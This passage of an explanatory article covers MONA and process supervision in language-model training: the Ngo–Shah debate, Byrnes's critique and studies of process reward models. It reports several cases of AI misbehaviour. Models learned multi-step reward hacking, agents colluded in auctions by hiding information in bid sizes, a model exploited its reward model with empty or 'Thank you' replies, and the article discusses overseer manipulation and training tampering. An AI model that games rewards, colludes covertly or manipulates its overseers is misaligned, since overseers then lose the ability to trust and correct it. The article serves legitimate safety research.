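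The coding experiment also began from a deliberately weakened model. Gemini was already so good at such problems that MONA would not have improved it, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. Its improvement under MONA may therefore be largely a recovery of skills it already had. Under ordinary training, the model learned the exploit even without this prompt. The researchers believe that the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

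The same prompt made the grader more competent than the model it was grading. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah said he would bet that a less capable grader could do the job too, since checking one test is easy. The experiment did not test this, but a method meant for AI systems that surpass their overseers needs to work when the grader is less capable than the model.

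Random noise is also less harmful than systematic error. Real overseers make the same mistakes repeatedly, and an agent can learn to exploit them. Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be more of a problem, but he expected that people's biases would seldom favour the first move of an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an environment that they left out of their main results, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary full-horizon reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in the size of their bids, and earned more when they did. But no arrangement lasted, and they ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA. Full-horizon training therefore did not reliably find an available multi-step exploit,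 which the researchers attributed to the learning set-up, with its long episodes and two agents changing at once.

Shah said the team had tried more realistic tasks but could not get ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at the time. In 2025, he and Lindner thought this had become easier.

### The dispute over short-horizon training

In 2020, well before these experiments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued against short-horizon training in general. He thought that judging actions by their predicted consequences was a severe handicap, and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit. Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, replied at length.

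Ngo's most technical argument was that any approval score can be turned into an ordinary reward that leads to the same behaviour. From the approval for the present action, subtract γ times the highest approval available at the next step:

converted reward = A(s₁, a₁) − γ × (the highest A(s₂, a₂) available in s₂)

Here A is the approval function. In the test-writing example, which uses invented numbers, the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.6. The best available score at step two is 0.7 after thorough tests and 1.0 after easy ones. With γ = 1, the converted rewards for step one are 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the step-two scores back and gets 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 for easy ones. It now chooses thorough tests, as one-step training does, because the subtraction cancels whatever the first step would gain from the second.

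Shah accepted the mathematics but questioned why one would convert approval into a reward. Approval already measures how good each action is, and the conversion discards that information, so the agent has to work it out again. Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If tampering can raise a later reward, a full-horizon agent, unlike a one-step agent, has an incentive to reach the point where it can tamper. He did not think this mattered much in practice, because an agent was unlikely to find a way to alter its training code by chance unless it already wanted to.

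MONA's experiments are consistent with Ngo's equivalence because they varied the horizon and kept the rewards the same. Ngo varied both, and designed one of his two sets of rewards to cancel the later gains. The experiments support the more practical claim that the horizon can determine whether a model learns to cheat when it is trained on step scores a developer might actually write down.

Ngo also argued that short-horizon training need not produce short-horizon thinking. If an overseer approves of actions that will turn out well in a year, an agent that can predict which actions those are will earn more approval, so it has good reason to plan. Shah agreed more than once, and said he did not regard short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method. MONA's incentive theorem doesn't depend on the agent thinking short-term.

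The sharpest exchange was about whether the overseer should see an action's consequences before judging it. One objection was that an overseer would have to judge actions without seeing their results. Shah replied that the overseer could watch the whole run first and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo pointed out that this would allow manipulation again, because an overseer fooled by a series of actions into thinking the result is wonderful would approve of every action in the series, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would have reinforced them. Shah conceded that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should have the overseer judge before that many have passed. Ngo conceded that his original argument had confused scoring an action after seeing its consequences with crediting it with later rewards, and he revised the text. He also granted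 that waiting would make approval training more competitive but more exposed to manipulation. MONA's rule against using outcomes gives up that advantage to avoid the exposure.

Ngo thought that prediction could be corrupted too. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book will contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is persuaded by its propaganda and approves. Ngo argued that an overseer who can't imagine the book in that much detail can't judge complicated but legitimate plans either.

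Filan put this example to Lindner, who agreed that such a strategy could score well under MONA but thought that training was unlikely to produce it. The example starts with an agent that is already scheming, whereas training makes small adjustments, each of which must look better to the overseer than the alternatives. Filan replied with a case that needs no scheming, in which a chemistry agent happens to make something mildly intoxicating. The overseer foresees giving it a thumbs-up later, while intoxicated, and so approves now. Lindner said that the future reward had leaked into the approval in this case, and that whoever designs the approval has to prevent such leaks, though he had no general method for doing so. The danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee that a plan will score highly but not that it will do so for a bad reason. An overseer who foresees neither, or both, will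 not approve. Lindner thought the dangerous case was less likely, but none of the three main experiments tested this.

Shah argued for approval on the grounds that a small error in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval usually can't. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles to collect points, which no human overseer would have approved of. Ngo replied that a person giving rewards could have stopped it too, and that approving of whatever seems likely to achieve a goal will also encourage an agent to gain power. Shah largely accepted the point about the boat, but took it to mean that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

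Ngo and Shah eventually agreed that they were divided over whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences will be. If they can't, Ngo's case is strong, because approval is only a guess at the reward. Shah admitted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by giving the overseer enough help from AI to stay more intelligent than the agent.

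### What carries the safety case

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Byrnes looked for the parts of Karnofsky's "process-based supervision" that make it safer. He added "MONA" to the title two years later, after Shah confirmed that MONA and process-based supervision were the same idea.

Byrnes identified three ingredients in the scheme. Two also appear in his reading of Karnofsky: the AI is confined while it thinks, and training adjusts only the thinking since its previous proposal, based on the judgement of auditors who review some proposals before anyone carries them out. The third is a modest aim. The scheme is meant to stop developers from accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour and does not claim to be a complete solution. The confinement also follows from MONA's definition of a step, which ends as soon as the environment responds.

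He distinguished two ways for a system to become dangerous. In the easier problem, an AI does something slightly manipulative or power-seeking, gets a better result, and is rewarded because nobody noticed, so it learns to do this more often and more skilfully. In the harder problem, the AI never misbehaves in training, then turns on its developers when it sees a chance. Byrnes agreed that the scheme solves the easier problem. The scheme would still teach the AI to write proposals that look better to auditors than they are, possibly to the point of disinformation, but he thought this much less serious than teaching it to escape.

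The harder problem is that the AI could still end up with long-term goals, even though no long-term result ever earned it a reward. An auditor's opinion of a proposal depends partly on what the auditor expects to happen, and those expectations are somewhat related to what really would happen. An AI that comes to care about real consequences will therefore tend to do well in audits, and the training will reinforce that concern. This is a mechanism for Ngo's claim that short-horizon training need not produce short-horizon thinking.

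Byrnes objected even more strongly to the cost. He asks readers to imagine an employee who believes, with every email, that the world will end the moment before it goes out, and that a boss at the gates of heaven will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. Even a lazy or corrupt employee cares a little about what happens after the email arrives. This one cares only about how it looks. Byrnes expected three kinds of useful action to suffer:

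- **Actions that depend on knowing the project.** An AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the work can't tell it from a thousand similar ones.
- **Actions that resolve the AI's own uncertainty.** The AI asks to buy a $225 safety standard because it says it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't check whether it really is unsure, so training rewards requests that sound informative.
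- **Actions that work for reasons people don't understand.** His example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled expert commentators and turned out to be excellent.

He suspected that an AI under these constraints might be unable to do anything significant. But he was picturing a future system that learns mainly by reinforcement and plans with its own model of the world, and he warned that the argument might not apply to language models. He thought the constraints might not make the systems of 2023 any less capable, and might even make them more capable. The coding experiment fits that guess, since the MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinary agent, but only because the ordinary agent's reward was faulty.

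### Where its designers would use it

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically optimise one reply at a time, which Lindner told Filan is more or less MONA already. The method would change how developers train agents that act over many steps. A developer might stop an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Lindner advised choosing the longest step within which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible.

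MONA's designers advised that the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need it, and that advice covers such agents too. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah gave the reason that there was then little serious reward hacking of any kind, let alone the multi-step kind. The paper makes an exception for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. It compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

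## Process supervision: scoring the steps of a solution

Under MONA, an overseer estimates how much an action will help later. Process supervision usually requires a narrower judgement of whether a step is right. In mathematics, people can often make that judgement from the working so far, and OpenAI collected about 800,000 such judgements for a 2023 study. That study and a smaller one from DeepMind are the main early evidence that feedback on steps need not make a model worse at its task. But most of this evidence comes from using step scores to choose among finished solutions, which is a poor guide to what happens when a model trains on those scores.

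### From human labels to step scores

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution. To build one, developers have a language model write solutions line by line, pay people to label the lines, and train a second model to predict the labels. Given a problem and the solution so far, the second model outputs the probability that the latest step is correct, which serves as the step's score.

The meaning of a score depends on the annotators' instructions. In the 2022 DeepMind study, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something false, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the first major mistake counted as correct, and all steps from that point on counted as incorrect.

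In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), annotators labelled each step of a solution positive, neutral or negative. They saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. This kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one.

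For comparison, both studies used an outcome reward model, which is trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. Developers need this prediction because new problems have no answer key.

Developers can use either kind of reward model in two ways. One is to have a model write many solutions to the same problem and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model that wrote them, so it can only find solutions that the model already produces occasionally. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, a model asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100° succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, and the process reward model picked out a correct solution.

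The step scores can also be used as a reward during training. The model being trained then learns to write whatever scores well, including steps that the reward model overrates. When the reward model is only choosing among finished solutions, a scoring mistake might lead to a few bad choices, but in training the model can learn to write the overrated steps every time.

### One score for a whole solution

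To compare finished solutions, developers have to turn several step scores into one number, and the method can change the winner. Suppose a process reward model gives these invented scores to three solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

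A scores highest under the product, B under the minimum and C under the sum, even though C's last step is probably wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly penalises long solutions, since each extra step multiplies the total by a number below one. The minimum is the score of the weakest step. Under the sum, several good steps, or simply more steps, can make up for a bad one.

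Using the product or the minimum of the step scores made little difference. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product led to a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as negative, the product led to a correct answer on 77.4% and the minimum on 77.8%. Using the sum causes much bigger problems, but mainly in training.

### School arithmetic: right answers for wrong reasons

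Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They started from a language model with 70 billion weights and trained it in several ways. The most process-focused approach trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. The most outcome-focused approach started with five worked examples in the prompt, then repeatedly trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Other versions added a reward model to choose among 96 solutions, to select what the model trained on, or to do both.

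They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They were interested in reasoning error for safety reasons, because checking answers against a key doesn't reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer.

| Training | How the system chose its answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
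|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome reward model, no imitation | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
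| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the main result. Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation, using one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem instead of hundreds. But more of its right answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model trained on final answers correctly found that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

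The reasoning error rates are rough estimates. For each system, two raters checked 200 solutions with right answers, and they often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters found it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The imitating model made fewer errors by either measure, but the differences among the last three rows are too small to mean much.

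Although the outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, it judged reasoning surprisingly well. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to check the final answer by working it out itself. This would explain why reinforcement learning on the model's scores produced much better reasoning than training directly on final answers.

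The researchers warned against expecting the same result outside arithmetic. In arithmetic, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns to recognise good reasoning. But an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings for it. The process reward model also relied partly on outcome supervision, because the researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions and so started its training from the outcome reward model.

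### Competition mathematics and the "negative alignment tax"

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset and versions of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

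To get more from each label, the researchers mostly gave annotators solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. Such a solution must contain at least one step that the model had scored wrongly. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

Each reward model chose one of up to 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model's choices were correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead grew as the number of candidates increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scores above the correct ones. The process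 reward model did not get worse on these problems.

The reward model could still accept a wrong step. In one problem, two people each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model's solution counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, but did not account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice gave him. It gave the probability as 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the reward model accepted the mistaken step.

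These two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human annotators to label identical sets of solutions, then trained one small reward model on labels for each step, one on labels for whole solutions, and one on final-answer checks. Step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size. The large process reward model also did best on recent science and mathematics exams, where the solutions it chose were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

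The study seems to contradict the earlier one, which found similar final-answer errors for both kinds of feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision became the better method as the number of step labels grew.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. If process supervision is safer and also works better, developers have no reason to avoid it.

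The experiment does not fully support that claim. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and did no reinforcement learning on the step scores. They showed that step labels make a better judge of finished solutions, but did not test whether a model trained to score well with that judge would be safer or more capable. They also graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so the study has no figures for reasoning error to compare with those from 2022. Their measure of performance left out the cost of the step labels, whereas outcome labels are free when there is an answer key. They said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

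### Training on the scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and then used its scores as rewards to train three small open models from the Qwen family, a step the OpenAI study had left out. The reward model set a new record on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. It averaged 57.5 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

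Training collapsed after 25 updates when it used the usual sum of rewards from each step onwards. The reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to mistaken calculations, so the model being trained learned to write the remarks and never attempt the calculation. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% to about 30%.

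The researchers' remedy was to replace the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. Solution C in the earlier table shows the difference. With no discounting, its first step would get these credits:

| Rule | Credit for C's first step |
|---|---|
| Sum of this and all later scores | 4.0 |
| Minimum of this and all later scores | 0.2 |
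| This step's score only | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores rewards the early steps of a solution even when it ends badly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a structural bias that lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones. Taking the minimum removes that bias but is as far-sighted as the sum, since a mistake in the fifth step lowers the credit for the first. Of the methods in the table, only the one in the last row is myopic.

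With the minimum, training on step scores alone brought one of the models to an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked final answers. Methods that used step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. This somewhat supports the idea that step feedback helps with credit assignment.

In every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone, the model being trained eventually learned to exploit it. In one run this happened at update 270, when the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads a solution in order and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it did not penalize a polite opening. Cheng and colleagues reported the best saved version from each run, which makes a method that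 later breaks down look better than it is.

Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems made training much more stable and raised the average to 53.3%. This result supports mixing the two kinds of feedback, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to train without outcomes. A one-step horizon would not have prevented the empty replies either, because a single "Thank you" earns its high score immediately.

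DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1. *VeriGate* (2026) explains more generally that these reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors. A process reward model that is better at scoring ordinary solutions may still be exploitable when another model is trained against it.

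### The safety case

The safety case for process supervision predates these experiments and applies beyond mathematics. In its 2022 post, Ought compared trusting a system because similar systems have worked before with trusting it because people understand its parts and how they fit together. The second reason is why engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work without having seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

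Ought expected two benefits from AI systems that people could trust for the second reason. They could help with tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results come too late or cost too much to train on. Without such systems, AI might become much better at predicting consequences thirty minutes ahead than thirty years ahead. They would also avoid the danger of a system learning to game its outcome measure. Ought argued that a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is easier than doing the job.

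The post also predicted that either approach could become entrenched. Developers who start with understandable parts can almost always improve some overall measure by training all the parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings, and going back is hard. A process-based system, by contrast, might evaluate each proposed change to its parts before making it, and reject any that improved the results but made the parts harder to understand.

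Ought admitted that this second kind of entrenchment looked much more fragile. In the comments, a reader asked why anyone would build in such a rule when the system's operators would be under strong pressure to train for results. The reader thought process-based systems had a better chance if general-purpose parts turned out cheaper to reuse than to retrain. Another commenter replied that developers have their own reason for caution, because a system trained only for results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

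In 2022, Ought thought process-based systems were still ahead, since most software used little machine learning. But it noted that end-to-end training had already won in computer vision and language processing, and it considered the overall competition between the two approaches undecided. The later success of outcome rewards in reasoning models fits Ought's expectation that developers would be drawn more strongly to outcome-based training. Even if outcome-based training won elsewhere, Ought hoped developers would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided that somebody had worked out how to build them by then.

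Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the AI company's research plans, made a similar case. It compared training on outcomes to learning by trial and error, and training on process to learning from a coach who cares more about technique than about winning practice games. It argued that with process training, human experts would continue to understand what an AI system does, because the system would have to justify each step to them. The system would not be rewarded for succeeding by obscure or harmful means, and overseers would mark down steps such as deceiving people or acquiring resources. Anthropic thought process training might be the most promising route to safe systems at human level and somewhat beyond.

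The argument assumes that overseers can recognise a deceptive step and that training rewards *only* the process. Anthropic wanted to find out when safety problems would arise from mixing process and outcome feedback, and Cheng and colleagues got their best results with such a mixture.

### Correct steps and useful steps

Ought and Anthropic had in mind something closer to approval-directed training than to the process reward models that researchers built for mathematics. Ought's overseer judges a business decision before its results are known, and Anthropic's overseer rewards a process partly for being effective, whereas a process reward model mostly judges whether a step is correct.

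A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. When simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, a solver can correctly apply many trigonometric identities, but most attempts fail because it is hard to tell which ones will help. Someone who checks only for mistakes has no reason to prefer a helpful identity, as a far-sighted overseer would.

OpenAI's annotators ran into this difficulty early in the project, when they labelled several possible next steps at a time and the solution continued from one they had approved. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps, which were reasonable but frustratingly slow. The instructions reserved the positive label for steps that also made progress, so the labels partly reflected how useful a step was. But the scoring rule that worked best treated neutral steps as positive, which discarded that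 information. The DeepMind annotators also looked ahead a little, since they had to mark a dead end as a mistake.

When step scores don't distinguish useful steps from idle ones, standard reinforcement learning relies on later scores to do so. For example, a helpful mathematical identity leads to a correct final answer, which is also scored as a step, and training passes some of that score back to the identity. Approval-directed training instead includes a step's expected later usefulness in its own score, so it doesn't need later rewards. This difference is the second departure, and it matters for safety because later scores reward a multi-step exploit in the same way as a helpful identity. In the MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on step scores still produced multi-step reward hacking.

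One method that Uesato and colleagues tested is an exception, because it selected each line separately and so had a horizon of one step. It provides rare evidence of how much a short horizon reduces accuracy when the scores mainly measure correctness. When the system could choose among 96 solutions, its final-answer error was 12.9%, against 12.7% for the version that selected whole solutions. When it had to give a single answer, the gap was wider, at 34.4% against 31.2%, though both were better than the starting model's 41.1%. The two versions also used different reward models, so the horizon may not explain the whole gap.

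That is a small drawback, but school arithmetic is an easy test. Its solutions leave little room for steps that are correct but pointless, and the model had already learned from human solutions which steps people usually take. Success on harder tasks would depend more on how well the overseer can foresee which steps will help.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the research behind ProcessBench found that existing process reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Researchers have since built process reward models for science and medicine, and *BioPRM* (2026) introduces one for checking the steps of biology laboratory protocols. But *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that most of the research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic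 determines whether a step is correct.

An agent's actions are often hard to judge before the task is finished. For example, it may be unclear until then whether a programming assistant was right to open one file before another. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models for agents therefore have to estimate an action's value from its eventual outcome. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that in mathematics, the cost of expert annotators had already led developers to generate step labels automatically, often by running the rest of the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds.

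## Step scores derived from outcomes

Developers turned to automatic step labels to save money, but this also changed what a step score measures. A person labeling a line of algebra judges the line itself, while most automatic methods score it by the outcomes that tend to follow. This matters for approval-directed training because a one-step horizon stops training from passing later rewards back to an earlier action, but has no effect on later rewards already included in that action's score.

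### Finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. It measures this potential by having a second language model, the completer, finish a partial solution several times, then checking each final answer against the answer key. Each completion, from a given point to the end of the task, is called a rollout.

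Suppose Ana has three boxes of four pencils and gives away five pencils, so she has seven left. Here are two possible first steps, with invented results from eight rollouts each:

| First step | Rollouts that answer 7 | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She has 3 × 4 = 12 pencils" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "She has 3 + 4 = 7 pencils" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft score is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. The hard score is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise. In the pencil problem, the second step is wrong, and most rollouts from it subtract five and answer 2. But one skips the subtraction and gets the correct answer, 7, so the hard score counts the step as good.

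More rollouts make this mistake more likely. If a wrong step leads to the right answer one time in eight, the hard score will accept it 41% of the time with four rollouts and 66% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they labelled 160 steps of school arithmetic by hand. Hard scores agreed with their labels 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more, while soft scores kept getting closer to the labels. The researchers still used hard scores from eight rollouts, because these were easier to train on and the resulting reward models were about equally good.

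They labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way and trained process reward models on them. Using one as the reward raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so step scores had a modest advantage. The rollouts took a lot of computing power, though Wang and colleagues say they cost much less than human annotation.

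A rollout score depends on the completer as well as the step, because a weak completer can fail after a correct step and a strong one can recover from a bad step. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, larger completers produced better labels, and one not trained on the questions produced much worse labels.

The labels are also a poor guide to where a solution goes wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels averaged 28.9 out of 100, while one built from the same base model with OpenAI's human labels averaged 56.5. The gap was small on school arithmetic (62.5 versus 68.2) but large on the hardest problems (7.7 versus 44.3).

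### Scoring the change in the chance of success

The share of successful rollouts measures how promising the solution is after a step, which is not the same as how much the step helped. A pointless step in a promising solution still gets a high score. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring the difference instead:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

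Suppose a solution starts with a 0.6 chance of success. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finds a useful identity | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Makes a mistake in the algebra | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The first row describes a real case. When Setlur and colleagues included a second model's chance of success in the reward, the model in training learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The second model could usually solve the problem from there, so this line earned a reward even though it made no progress. In one example, the model restated a question about choosing a committee of four from 25 people and wrote down the right formula, but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Under progress scoring, the restatement would have earned about zero.

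Setlur and colleagues measured progress by how much a step changes the chance that a second model, which they called the prover, will succeed. They needed a second model because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits an action by how much it changes the expected reward of the model in training. Adding that model's own progress would produce the same update as using outcome rewards alone.

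A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the trained model's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. For a prover that gets four attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right, the chance would rise from 0.34 to 0.76, a clear gain. With 32 attempts, it would rise only from 0.97 to almost 1, and the step would seem to matter little. In the experiments, a prover with 2 billion weights worked best even for training a model with 9 billion.

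Models trained on progress and outcomes together were over 7% more accurate on MATH than models trained with an outcome reward model alone, and needed about a sixth as much training data. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved accuracy by only 1% or 2%. The result is good evidence that step rewards help with credit assignment, but we can learn little from it about whether the reasoning is sound. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should help a model reach correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find them. Rewarding steps this way makes sense when the answer key is reliable, but it gives up the reason Ought and Anthropic gave for process supervision, which was to reward methods that people can understand and endorse.

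### Step rewards without rollouts

Implicit process reward models avoid the cost of rollouts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes them as models that infer step rewards from weaker evidence, such as whether the final answer was right. One way to do this is to train a language model on the outcomes of complete runs and compare it with a reference model. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) defines the reward for a step as

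β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. With β = 1, a step with a probability of 0.3 under the trained model and 0.1 under the reference model earns log 3, or about 1.10. A step whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05 earns −0.69. The rewards for all the steps add up to a score for the run, and training aims to give the better of two runs the higher total. Nobody tells the model which steps deserve the credit.

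The experiments in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level data brought no further improvement. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses step scores derived from outcomes during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps deriving these scores from outcome labels as training goes on and combines them with the outcome reward. PRIME works only for tasks with two possible outcomes, such as pass or fail.

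Implicit rewards also do badly at locating mistakes. Fan and colleagues used the method from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* to train a model on 197,000 examples, and it averaged 41.5 on ProcessBench. A reward model that PRIME's developers trained on outcomes alone averaged 34.5. An overseer could not rely on such scores to find where a solution went wrong, even if they help a model learn faster.

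### A judge trained only on final verdicts

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), produces a much better checker of steps without being given any step labels. It trains a judge and doesn't change the model that solves the problems. The judge reads a complete solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if the prediction about the whole solution is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Training then reinforces or discourages the judge's entire response, including those labels.

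This works because checking the steps carefully helps the judge reach the right verdict. Trained on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, a judge with 4 billion weights improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It beat GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which scored about 79 without special training, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini, which scored 87.9. The gain depended on the judge writing out its reasoning. In a comparison using another version of the 4-billion-weight model, the score rose by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 points when the judge gave only labels.

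Fan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much the judge's written thoughts must reveal about the steps. In words, it is:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known

The last term is usually small in mathematics, where the correctness of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right. It is larger for agents, which can fail by never taking a necessary action, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively, even if no single step was clearly wrong.

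The results on agent tasks were correspondingly weaker. Fan and colleagues tested three judges on finding the first error in an agent's run, and their average accuracy rose by 2.5, 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points. The best of them still found the first error only 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7%. One judge got worse on a set of questions that require combining information from several documents. Approval training is meant for this kind of task, which has many actions and no step-by-step logic to check.

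Even in mathematics, a judge can learn to predict outcomes without learning to check steps. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at final verdicts, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong.

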